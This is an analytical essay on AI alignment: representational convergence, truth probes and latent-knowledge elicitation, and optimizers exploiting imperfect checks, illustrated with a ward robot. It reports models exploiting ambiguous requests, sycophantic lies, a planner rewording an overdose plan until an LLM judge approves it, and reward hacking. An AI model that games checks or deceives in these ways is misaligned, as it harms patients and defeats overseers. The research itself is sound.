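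Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went further and translated vectors from one network to another. They used text-embedding models, which give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. Each model has its own coordinates, so vectors from two models are often impossible to compare directly. Their program, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from each of two models. The vectors come from different texts, so there are no matching pairs to learn from. The program looks for a translation that meets several requirements, including these:

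- The translated vectors should look, as a group, like genuine vectors of the target model.
- Translating a vector there and back should return the original.
- Two vectors should be about as similar after translation as before.

Jha and colleagues tested a translation by applying it to the vectors of new texts and checking how often the nearest genuine vector in the target model came from the same text.

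| Texts and models | Vectors to choose from | Correct matches, worst to best pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers like those in training | 8,192 | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1% to 100% |
| Translation to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 8,192 | 0% to 72% |

The success on ordinary text is remarkable, since guessing would be right about once in 8,192 tries. On the medical records, which are the best guide to the ward, the program was right less than half the time in 12 of the 20 translations. The only perfect scores on these records came from translating between two models whose vectors already matched on the training material without translation. The method is also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several training runs.

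Several papers from 2026 dispute how much networks share. Wider networks use longer vectors, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. Deeper networks can also score higher because they offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) estimated these effects by shuffling which caption went with which image, then corrected the scores of 204 pairs of vision and language models. After the correction, the correlation between the score and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

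Neighbour overlap has its own weakness, because in a small collection even an input's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared each input's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and a language model. The models shared 13.5% of these neighbours in a collection of 1,024 image–caption pairs, but only 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbours of a car photo in a vision model are cars photographed in the same pose, while the nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model are captions about the same model of car. The overlap held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models agree on broad categories but organize the details within them differently.

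Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, challenge both critiques. They argue that the fall in overlap is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours out of 15 million lie much closer to an input than ten out of 1,024. They also show that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend because it applies to the best match among many layers. When they compared fixed layers, the trend kept its direction, so they regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports agreement on one global feature, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. But according to Shi and colleagues, about 88% of the links that two networks share join an input to its nearest neighbour.

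Whatever explains the fall in overlap, the fine scale matters most for a safety specification, because harm, tissue damage and reported distress are similar concepts. Two networks could sort things into identical broad categories and still differ in whether they classify a useful surgical incision as harm.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested whether the shared structure also affects what networks do. For each word, they calculated the direction in a network's internal vectors that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. They compared how 23 language models from five families arranged 1,456 such directions. In late layers, the average similarity between families was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and shuffled words score about 0. The similarity was 0.64 for the fixed vectors that the models use to score words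 at the output, so the layers in between make the models more alike.

They then used 1,446 words to fit a rotation that maps directions in a text-only model to directions in a model that also processes images. "Dog" and "elephant" were not among these words. When they rotated the difference between the two words' directions into the second model and added it to a photo of a dog, the model identified the animal as an elephant. This is better evidence than similarity scores alone, because the transferred direction changed the answer in the expected way. Unlike vec2vec, however, this method needs a list of matching words, and the image tests involved visible objects, not harm.

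Some of the agreement may come from how people build networks rather than from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random, untrained weights were more similar to one another than trained models were. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data. Since nearly all these networks learn from text and photographs that people made, their agreement is weak evidence that the concepts come from nature alone. The engineers might not mind, because they want human concepts. But they would have less reason to expect the same concepts in a system that learned mainly from its own experience.

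### Why the agreement is not trivial

One could object, as Newman did to Russell, that the resemblance between networks is trivial. Suppose network A represents four ward notes as vectors: "drowsy", "sleepy", "bleeding" and "wound reopened". It places the first two closest to each other, and likewise the last two. Some relation among network B's vectors must have the same pattern, because we can define one by listing B's vectors for the same pairs of notes.

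The experiments don't allow this, because they compare A's nearest neighbours with B's, and B's vectors already determine which notes are near which. If each note's nearest neighbour in B were random, all four would match A's once in 81 times. Two unrelated networks would share about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs, but Koepke and colleagues found 13.5%.

Vec2vec comes closer to Newman's construction because it learns its own mapping. Without restrictions, one could match a million vectors with another million in any way, but most of these mappings would not preserve the similarities between vectors. When Jha and colleagues dropped that requirement for one pair of models, correct matches fell from 91% to zero, although dropping some of the other requirements had the same effect. The final test also uses the true pairs, which were not used in training, so a mapping that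 existed only because both sets had the same size would fail it.

Similarities between vectors still do not determine what the vectors are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that convergence gives no criterion for a representation's content, and connects this to the disjunction problem. On the ward, two classifiers trained on the nurses' records might agree in every detail because both respond to noticed harm. Their agreement would then be no evidence that either had the engineers' concept.

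### If the hypothesis fails

Wentworth thinks the hypothesis accounts for most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI. He has described, in admittedly simplified form, what would follow if it were badly wrong. Suppose people build systems far more powerful than themselves, and nobody can translate human concepts faithfully into the systems' concepts. The systems then cannot reliably follow instructions, because nothing inside them corresponds to what the words mean. Researchers who inspect their internal workings find at best rough correlations with familiar concepts. A system that tries to keep humans alive preserves whatever fits its own concept of "human", and may replace us with something that needs fewer resources. In such a world, Wentworth would consider a 99% probability of catastrophe reasonable. He puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about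 the hypothesis at perhaps 10 to 20%.

Yudkowsky has called the thinking of a powerful AI utterly alien, but in reply to Wentworth he said he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in such a system. He expects less overlap with human concepts about possible actions, and the least with concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind, such as "easy to understand". What is easy depends on who is trying to understand it, and a machine that never experiences effort may have no use for the concept. Yudkowsky believes that human values depend on human minds in the same way.

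This is a good reason to doubt that results about dogs and elephants carry over to harm. One can reply that people's values affect their behaviour, so any system that predicts people well has a use for a concept of those values. But people often act against the values they profess. A system might therefore have one concept for what patients say is bad for them and another for what they try to avoid, and neither has to match harm.

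Neither man thinks that current training methods can reliably direct a system towards what its builders intend, even if the system has the right concept. For instance, a network might represent harm and noticed harm separately, but training on the nurses' records could still attach the output labelled "Harms" to noticed harm.

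## Honesty and truth as predicates over an AI system's internal states

"Harms" is about patients, and the engineers can examine patients. A predicate for honesty is also about the robot. To tell a lie from an honest mistake, such as a wrong dose read off the worn scale, the engineers need to know which figure the robot itself had stored. They could write the requirement like this:

N: ∀s (Asserts(s) → Accepts(s))

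N requires that, for every statement s, if the robot asserts s, then it represents s as true. This is only part of honesty, since a robot can also mislead with true statements, as in the example of the disabled alarms. But it is the part researchers have mostly tried to measure. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) defines dishonesty in nearly the same terms, as output that contradicts knowledge encoded in the language model.

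"Asserts" is easy to bind because anyone can read the robot's output, but "accepts" is harder. If the robot runs on a neural network, its internal states are long lists of numbers, called activations, and none of them is labeled "patient b is well". Someone has to supply a function that takes activations and returns yes or no. Researchers call a small trained function of this kind a probe. Farquhar and colleagues leave open whether language models really believe anything. They require only that something in a network's weights makes its predictions consistently successful.

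One can also define lying by behaviour alone. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts from the Liars' Bench dataset, which counts a language model's reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and then got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. This definition needs no probe, but it covers only instructed lies about questions whose answers people already know.

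### Searching for truth by consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a network's representation of truth without telling the probe any answers. They reasoned that truth obeys logical rules that few other features of a text obey. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
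2. Run both texts through the language model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe, which adds up the activations with adjustable weights and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. This number is meant to be the probability that the text is true.

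Let p⁺ be the probe's number for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its number for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to minimize this loss, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term requires one of the probabilities to be close to zero. The table shows the loss on a single question.

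| Probe's verdict | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both texts are true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| probably yes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| certainly yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| certainly no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe's final answer is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above one half. On ten collections of questions, averaged over five language models, these answers were right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards particular answers gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. These results suggested that logical rules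 could be used to locate what a network represents as true even when its output is false.

### Why any yes-or-no feature passes

The last two rows of the table both have zero loss, and the method provides no way to tell which of them is right. Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let h be any function that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. The probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has the lowest possible loss, and its final answers are exactly h. We can prove this by substituting these values into the loss. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero.

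In the ward example, the four questions are whether action 1 harmed patient a, whether action 1 harmed patient b, and the same for action 2. If action 1 harms a and nothing else happens, the true answers are yes, no, no, no. A probe that answers "yes" if the question mentions patient a and "no" otherwise gives yes, no, yes, no. Both sets of answers have zero loss, as do the other 14 possible sets.

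A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. It uses a corrected confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which treats numbers near 0 and near 1 alike. The probe with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 then has a loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and its answer is "yes". Replacing each number with one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which keeps the loss at 0.02 but changes the answer to "no". We can do this for any selection of questions, so for any set of answers, every probe has a counterpart that gives those answers with the same loss.

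The theorems guarantee that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not be linear and that training may not find them. Which feature training finds depends on which is most prominent in the activations, and they tested this by adding distractions to the prompts.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether probes of the language model Chinchilla could tell if film reviews were positive. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting values, produced a probe that sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

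They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, also assigned at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, not the content of the review. An instruction-tuned version of another model was less affected, but it showed the same pattern once the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probe may have tracked whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, rather than Alice's opinion as such.

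Their third experiment avoids this problem. Alice classifies texts by topic but refuses to say "company" because she dislikes capitalism, and the prompt does not include her answer for the text being classified. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would have given. On other topics they were mostly right.

Contrast-consistent search probably did well originally because truth happened to be prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation from the original results showing that a simpler method is about 97 to 98% as effective. The simpler method takes the direction in which the activations of the paired texts differ most, and it makes no use of logical consistency. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair contrast-consistent search for cases where something other than knowledge is most prominent.

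### How this compares with Putnam's argument

Like Putnam, Farquhar and colleagues take constraints that are supposed to single out one interpretation and construct others that meet them equally well. Putnam's permuted readings all agree about which sentences are true, but their rival probes disagree. In that respect the probes are more like the reading on which "Harms" covers only (1, a), which made a false safety claim true.

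The constraint in contrast-consistent search is also much weaker than Putnam's, because it covers only a statement and its negation, one pair at a time. A stronger constraint could also require, for example, that a probe accept "A and B" exactly when it accepts both A and B. The original loss leaves open which of the probe's two answers means "true". The conjunction rule would at least settle that, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout makes "and" behave like "or". Burns and colleagues suggest using conjunctions in this way, although in their tests they scored each probe using whichever labelling was more accurate.

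Stronger logical demands would also exclude the probe that answers "yes" whenever a question mentions patient a, because it answers "yes" both when asked whether action 1 harmed a and when asked whether it left a unharmed. They would not exclude the probe that tracks Alice's opinions if those opinions are consistent. Any consistent set of opinions is true in some structure, so logic alone cannot distinguish hers from the facts. Adding logical rules therefore turns the weak constraint into Putnam's and leaves fewer but more troublesome rivals. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same difficulty for future methods, since representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a network predict text from the Internet.

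In practice, one can test probes but not permuted readings. Farquhar and colleagues knew which reviews were positive, and a probe trained on those labels worked well in all their experiments.

### Two reporters with the same training record

Labels help only if the people who supply them are right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which predates contrast-consistent search, describes what goes wrong when they aren't. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, calculates what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, so the information is somewhere in its internal states. The problem is to train another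 component, the reporter, to answer questions using that information.

The natural approach is to train the reporter on simple situations, in which people can be confident about what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well. The direct translator finds the predictor's internal variables for the diamond and translates them into human terms. The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from watching it. If the question is whether the diamond is still in the vault, they answer like this:

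| What happens | What the camera shows | Used in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody takes the diamond | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| a clumsy thief takes it | empty pedestal | yes | no | no |
| a thief tampers with the camera and takes it | diamond | no | no | yes |

Both make no errors in training. If the people who label the data make a mistake, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake. In the ward example, the human simulator corresponds to the classifier that learned the concept of noticed harm from the nurses' records.

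One could try to penalize the human simulator for something other than its answers. Christiano and colleagues go through several such penalties and look for a case in which each one fails:

- Penalize complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only needs a dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts get further from ours, and the model of human reasoning stays the same length.
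- Penalize computation. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. This fails if the reasoning people need for the training questions is cheap to imitate, though Christiano and colleagues find this idea more hopeful than a penalty on complexity.
- Penalize reporters that wait for the predicted video. This fails if a thief first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then establish what people will believe before it establishes whether the diamond is gone.

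The objection to a complexity penalty has the same form as Williams's objection to Lewis about extra layers beneath the quarks. The intended reading is simplest only if the world, in Lewis's case, or the predictor, in the case of the penalty, is close enough to human concepts.

These are worst cases, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately ignore how likely they are. They show that no penalty on the list is guaranteed to work, not that training will produce a human simulator. A forum post, *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, gives a reason to think it might. People recognize trees by some procedure that a good enough fake can fool. A network that predicts what people write needs a model of that procedure, mistakes included, much more than it needs a concept of what really is a tree. Telling the network in English that we mean real trees doesn't help, because it will interpret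 "real" in the same way.

The post also mentions an argument by Collin Burns for optimism. A list of correct answers to some questions that people can't yet answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, would distinguish the translator from the human simulator. The list could be short, so the translator must have a short description. The post replies that a problem with a short description may still take enormous computation to solve, so a neural network might not find the translator. This seems right, and nobody has such a list anyway.

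### Matching any network to any algorithm

So far the evidence about a network's internal states has been correlational. A better test is to change the states and see what happens. Researchers who study causal abstraction do this to find out whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task records in one internal variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

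To test whether a network has this variable, researchers run it on two sentences that differ in who gives, then copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds the variable from one run into the other. The test counts as a success if the network then outputs the name that the algorithm predicts. Because the variable may be spread over many activations, researchers first apply a one-to-one mapping to the activations, copy part of the result from one run into the other, and then undo the mapping.

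Sutter and colleagues prove that if any such mapping is allowed, the test excludes almost nothing. Take any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. Some mapping then makes the network pass perfectly, provided that:

- there are at most countably many possible inputs;
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
- in every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output;
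- the network has enough parts to match the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible mappings for language models with random, untrained weights. With these mappings, the models passed the test about Juana and Kristi perfectly. An untrained network still carries the sentence in scrambled form, so a powerful enough mapping can do the computation attributed to the network by working out who gives what to whom and then choosing activations that produce the right name.

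A linear mapping is too weak to do all of this. In the same experiment, linear mappings scored almost perfectly only for the fully trained network, and their scores rose roughly in line with the network's own ability at the task.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects such results with older "triviality arguments" in the philosophy of computation, which concern whether too many physical systems count as carrying out a given computation. In one of its examples, a circuit checks whether inputs 1 and 2 match and whether inputs 3 and 4 match, then outputs whether the two results agree. A second circuit checks whether inputs 1 and 2 match, calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs, and copies it to the output. The second circuit has no component for whether inputs 3 and 4 match, but this can be recovered from its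 two internal values, because inputs 3 and 4 match exactly when the result for inputs 1 and 2 is the same as the final answer. A one-to-one translation therefore turns each circuit into the other, and whether the second circuit "represents" the match between inputs 3 and 4 depends on which translations we accept.

Restricting the mappings plays the same role here as naturalness does in Lewis's answer to Putnam. Putnam let a predicate stand for any class of objects, and Sutter and colleagues let a variable be any function of the activations. Both allow so many candidates that one always fits, and the remedy is to admit only some of them. If the engineers bind "Accepts" with an unrestricted probe, they may find a match for the predicate even in an untrained network.

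But the restriction itself needs justification. Researchers usually defend linear mappings by hypothesizing that networks store information linearly, but there is strong evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better fit, and Lewis also left this trade-off vague.

Unlike Lewis, interpretability researchers can test a mapping on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible mapping failed. Geiger and colleagues also think generalization and prediction are the best way to approach these questions. A mapping that continues to work for new names, topics and situations is better evidence about the network than one that fits a single collection of sentences, however well.

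### Coherence as an extra constraint

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) adds a stronger requirement to logical consistency. Its method, internal coherence maximization, searches for labels that are also mutually predictable, meaning that the language model could guess each label from all the others. An arbitrary set of labels would usually fail this requirement because its labels are unrelated to one another. The paper reports that the method matches or exceeds human supervision on realistic tasks, and that an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet performed about as well when trained without human labels as when trained with them.

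*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that several such methods maximize, exactly or approximately, the joint probability that the original language model gives to all the answers. This is equivalent to choosing the answers with the shortest description in a code based on that model. The paper proves that the approach succeeds if the model's expectations approximate the process that generates the data well enough.

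This is again a preference for simplicity, but simplicity is measured relative to a language model trained on human text. It resembles Williams's proposal to measure naturalness by the length of definitions in English. People still supply the standard through the text they wrote, and the paper describes the procedure as semi-supervised. The procedure is therefore a promising way to recover concepts that people already apply well. It offers less assurance against the human simulator, because what a typical nurse would say about each patient is also consistent and easy to predict.

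### Truth probes on new kinds of lies

Probes trained on correct answers now work almost perfectly on the kind of material they were trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) scores each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. For the language model Llama-3.3-70B, every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of five kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but they worked on only some tests of honesty.

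Transfer in the opposite direction was worse. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not carry over to the five kinds of truth. A probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28, so it usually ranked the false statement higher. In networks that had not been trained as chat assistants, probes carried over much better between sycophancy and ordinary truth. This training therefore seems to change how a network represents sycophantic lies. The paper notes that poor transfer doesn't prove that the network lacks a general representation of truth, since a probe may have found something else.

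*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies one such alternative, the answer the robot is about to give. Suppose the engineers train a probe only on occasions when the robot answered truthfully. The correct answer is then always the one the robot is about to give, so the labels fit both equally well. A probe that tracks the robot's next answer would be useless for N, because it would indicate that the robot accepts whatever it asserts, and every lie would count as honest.

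A network that answers untruthfully often still encodes the correct answer internally. The paper describes work from 2024 in which probes on a network's middle layers usually gave the correct answer even when the network was about to answer untruthfully, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the untruthful output. Probes trained on the correct answers in untruthful cases recovered this information nearly as well as in truthful cases. But the paper cites evidence that rewarding a network for successful deception can make probes less reliable.

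von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on language models that were playing a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, especially when they had to compare correct and incorrect answers given under the same character. To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth went against some other feature that it normally accompanies. Many of the probes followed the other feature, such as whether the answer complied with the instructions or how likely the network was to produce it.

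Role-play also raises a question about what "Accepts" should mean. Suppose a nurse asks the robot to play a careless doctor for a training exercise, and in that role it says that 10 mg is safe for patient a. N is false if "Accepts" covers what the network represents about the real patient, but may be true if it covers what the character believes. This is the moderate kind of indeterminacy that Lewis described, and the engineers can choose either meaning. They would then need training data in which the truth, the character's beliefs, the instructions and the likely answer all differ, as von Klinski and colleagues recommend. They can collect such data for sedative doses, but not for the slow damage that only the robot foresees, because nobody else knows which label is correct.

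## How an optimizer finds unintended ways to satisfy a predicate

A sensor or probe that misclassifies one case in a thousand may be good enough for a robot that copies what nurses do. The same error rate is more worrying if the robot compares a million plans and carries out the one that scores best, because the misclassified plans may be among the highest scoring.

Suppose the engineers want patients to sleep, so the robot scores each plan by the hours of sleep it should produce. The robot may carry out a plan only if it passes a check that no oximeter reading will drop below 90%. Extra oxygen can keep oximeter readings up even when a patient is breathing slowly, so a plan that turns up the oxygen and then gives 10 mg of the sedative to patient a can pass the check and still harm the patient. A nurse probably wouldn't think of this plan, but it scores well because a larger dose brings longer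 sleep.

The general argument is this:

1. Some plans pass the check although they do what the check is meant to prevent. Call them wrong plans.
2. Wrong plans tend to score higher than the other plans that pass.
3. The planner chooses the plan with the highest score.
4. So the planner is more likely to choose a wrong plan than someone who picks at random.

Almost any sensor lets some wrong plans pass, but those plans don't always score higher than the rest. If the robot's scale misread a few vials at random, for example, plans that used those vials would score no better than others. With the oximeter, however, the large dose that makes the plan dangerous also raises its score. A further problem is that strong optimization leads to outputs unlike any that people tested the measure on, and high scores on those outputs no longer indicate quality, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the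 Era of Large Models* (2026). Nobody calibrated the ward's check on patients who receive both extra oxygen and an overdose.

### A million plans

Suppose a million plans pass the check and 1,000 of them are wrong. If wrong plans and good plans have the same distribution of scores, the highest-scoring plan is equally likely to be any of the million, so it has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the same as a plan picked at random.

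Suppose the scores of good plans and wrong plans each follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the average wrong plan scores two standard deviations higher. The best of the 999,000 good plans will be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average good plan. The best of the 1,000 wrong plans will be about 3.2 above the average wrong plan, and therefore about 5.2 above the average good one. The table shows how often a wrong plan scores highest for different gaps between the two averages.

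| Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | Chance that the best plan is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | over 99% |

Searching more plans can also make the chosen plan more likely to be wrong. With a gap of two, the best of 1,000 randomly drawn plans is wrong about 11% of the time, compared with 82% for the best of the full million. A faster planner can therefore make the robot more dangerous even though the check is no worse.

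### Searching over plans and searching over readings

A planner of this kind finds a case where the implemented predicate differs from the intended one. It does not reinterpret anything, since the binding stays the same throughout the search. Putnam's permuted readings would not let any additional plan pass, because they leave every truth value the same.

A system that follows a rule in English has to decide what the rule means. Suppose the rule is "Give patient b no more than 5 mg at night". This could limit each dose or the night's total. A robot whose goal is to make b sleep can do better under the per-dose reading, which lets it give 4 mg three times. If the robot compares the two readings and adopts the one that allows the better plan, it is literally choosing an interpretation.

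There is some evidence that language models do this. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) describes tests in which a model's system instructions gave it a goal, and a user with a competing aim then made an ambiguous request. Models selectively misunderstood the request to favour their instructions. To do this deliberately, a model has to notice both the conflict and the ambiguity.

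Still, an English speaker might have meant any of these readings, and nobody would take "dose" to refer to cherries. The engineers can remove this ambiguity by adding "in total".

The difference is less obvious when the check is a language model that judges written plans. A planner might try a hundred descriptions of the same overdose until the judge approves one. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same description, the planner is still searching for an input that the judge misclassifies, even though this looks like a dispute about meaning.

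### Programs that search for structures

Some programs search for structures in the logician's sense. The best known is the Analyzer for Alloy, a language that Daniel Jackson and his students developed for describing software designs. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (2026) explains that finite model finding means looking for structures, up to a size limit, that satisfy a set of first-order formulas. Alloy's Analyzer turns the user's constraints into a formula whose variables stand for statements that can be true or false, such as "action 1 is permitted". A general-purpose solver then looks for values that make the formula true. SMT solvers extend this approach to formulas that include arithmetic.

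The results are often degenerate. In a tutorial example about file directories, Practical Alloy's *Model finding* warns that the set of entries may be empty. The forum post *Unable to get simple example to produce a trace* describes a specification for saving bookmarks for which the Analyzer returned only histories where nothing happened. Jackson writes in the preface to *Software Abstractions* that new users of the tool are first amazed and then humiliated, because "What you write down doesn't mean exactly what you think it means."

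The ward's axioms would give similar results if the engineers left out A4, the axiom that the rules permit action 2. Most structures that satisfy the other axioms permit no action, so a solver that picked one at random would usually return a ward where the robot does nothing.

Unlike an optimizer, a model finder normally has no objective. Ringert and Sullivan point out in *Abstract Alloy Instances* that Alloy doesn't guarantee which structures users will see first or how informative they will be. A model finder returns degenerate structures because they are common or easy to find. A planner that maximizes sleep would never choose to do nothing, but it might choose a harmful plan even if such plans are one in a thousand, or one in a million.

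### Theorems about imperfect objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people value. Resources are limited, so the robot can lower any attribute a little to raise another. The paper proves that if the robot optimizes until the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to improve its score.

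Suppose the robot divides each hour between giving medicine, updating records and watching patients breathe. The staff value each task at the square root of the minutes spent on it, so the first few minutes of each task matter most. The robot's objective leaves out watching patients.

| Minutes for medicine, records and watching | Robot's objective | Value to the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 40 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
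| 20, 20, 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 25, 25, 10 | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| 30, 30, 0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

Optimization helps the staff at first, but then leaves them worse off than at the start. Their loss is limited because time spent watching patients cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if, roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Suitable diminishing returns are enough to meet the second condition. The result would not apply if the robot had to watch patients to time their doses, because watching them less would then lower its score.

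Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether an objective can be safe however it is optimized. They call a proxy objective hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true objective. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

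If the robot can also act at random, this second proxy fails too. It ranks cleaning the attic with probability ½ above cleaning only the kitchen, although the owner prefers a clean kitchen to a 50% chance of a clean attic. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the available policies include all small variations in the probabilities around some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two objectives ranks them all equally. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid this problem. For a finite set of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds as a correction.

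Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, a robot that maximizes the proxy for two rooms will clean both, so the ranking mistake never affects what it does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability also leaves open whether the resulting policy is harmful at all. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which is closer to what the engineers care about, reward hacking occurs if the optimized policy does worse than an existing baseline, such as typical human behaviour.

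Planners can exploit errors in a world model too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for two world models that rank policies differently, and then calculates how far ahead a robot can safely plan. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the engineers tolerate ranking mistakes unless the policies' values differ by more than 0.1 in both the model and reality. If the model's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than one in a thousand, the safe horizon is about 11 steps. Reducing that limit to one in a million extends the horizon to about 317. These are effective lengths, because the calculation gives later steps less weight. The error limit has to hold for every state and action, because the planner may find the exceptions even if the average error on ordinary plans is low.

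How often errors are extreme also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats each score as the true value plus an error. If the error is independent of the value and very large errors are rare enough, selecting higher scores keeps raising the true value. But if the error has a heavy tail, meaning huge errors are less rare, there are policies with arbitrarily high scores whose true value is about the same as without any optimization. Light tails alone do not make a check safe, because the bell curves in the million-plan example have light tails and a wrong plan still gets the highest score through its built-in advantage.

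*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that a very capable agent performs acceptably only if its objective carries at least D/p bits of information about what its designers want. D measures how far acceptable performance exceeds what the agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary objective, and p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent could bring about any particular outcome. For example, if acceptable performance has a value of 0.5, maximizing an arbitrary objective yields about 0.001, and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the objective must carry at least about 4 million bits.

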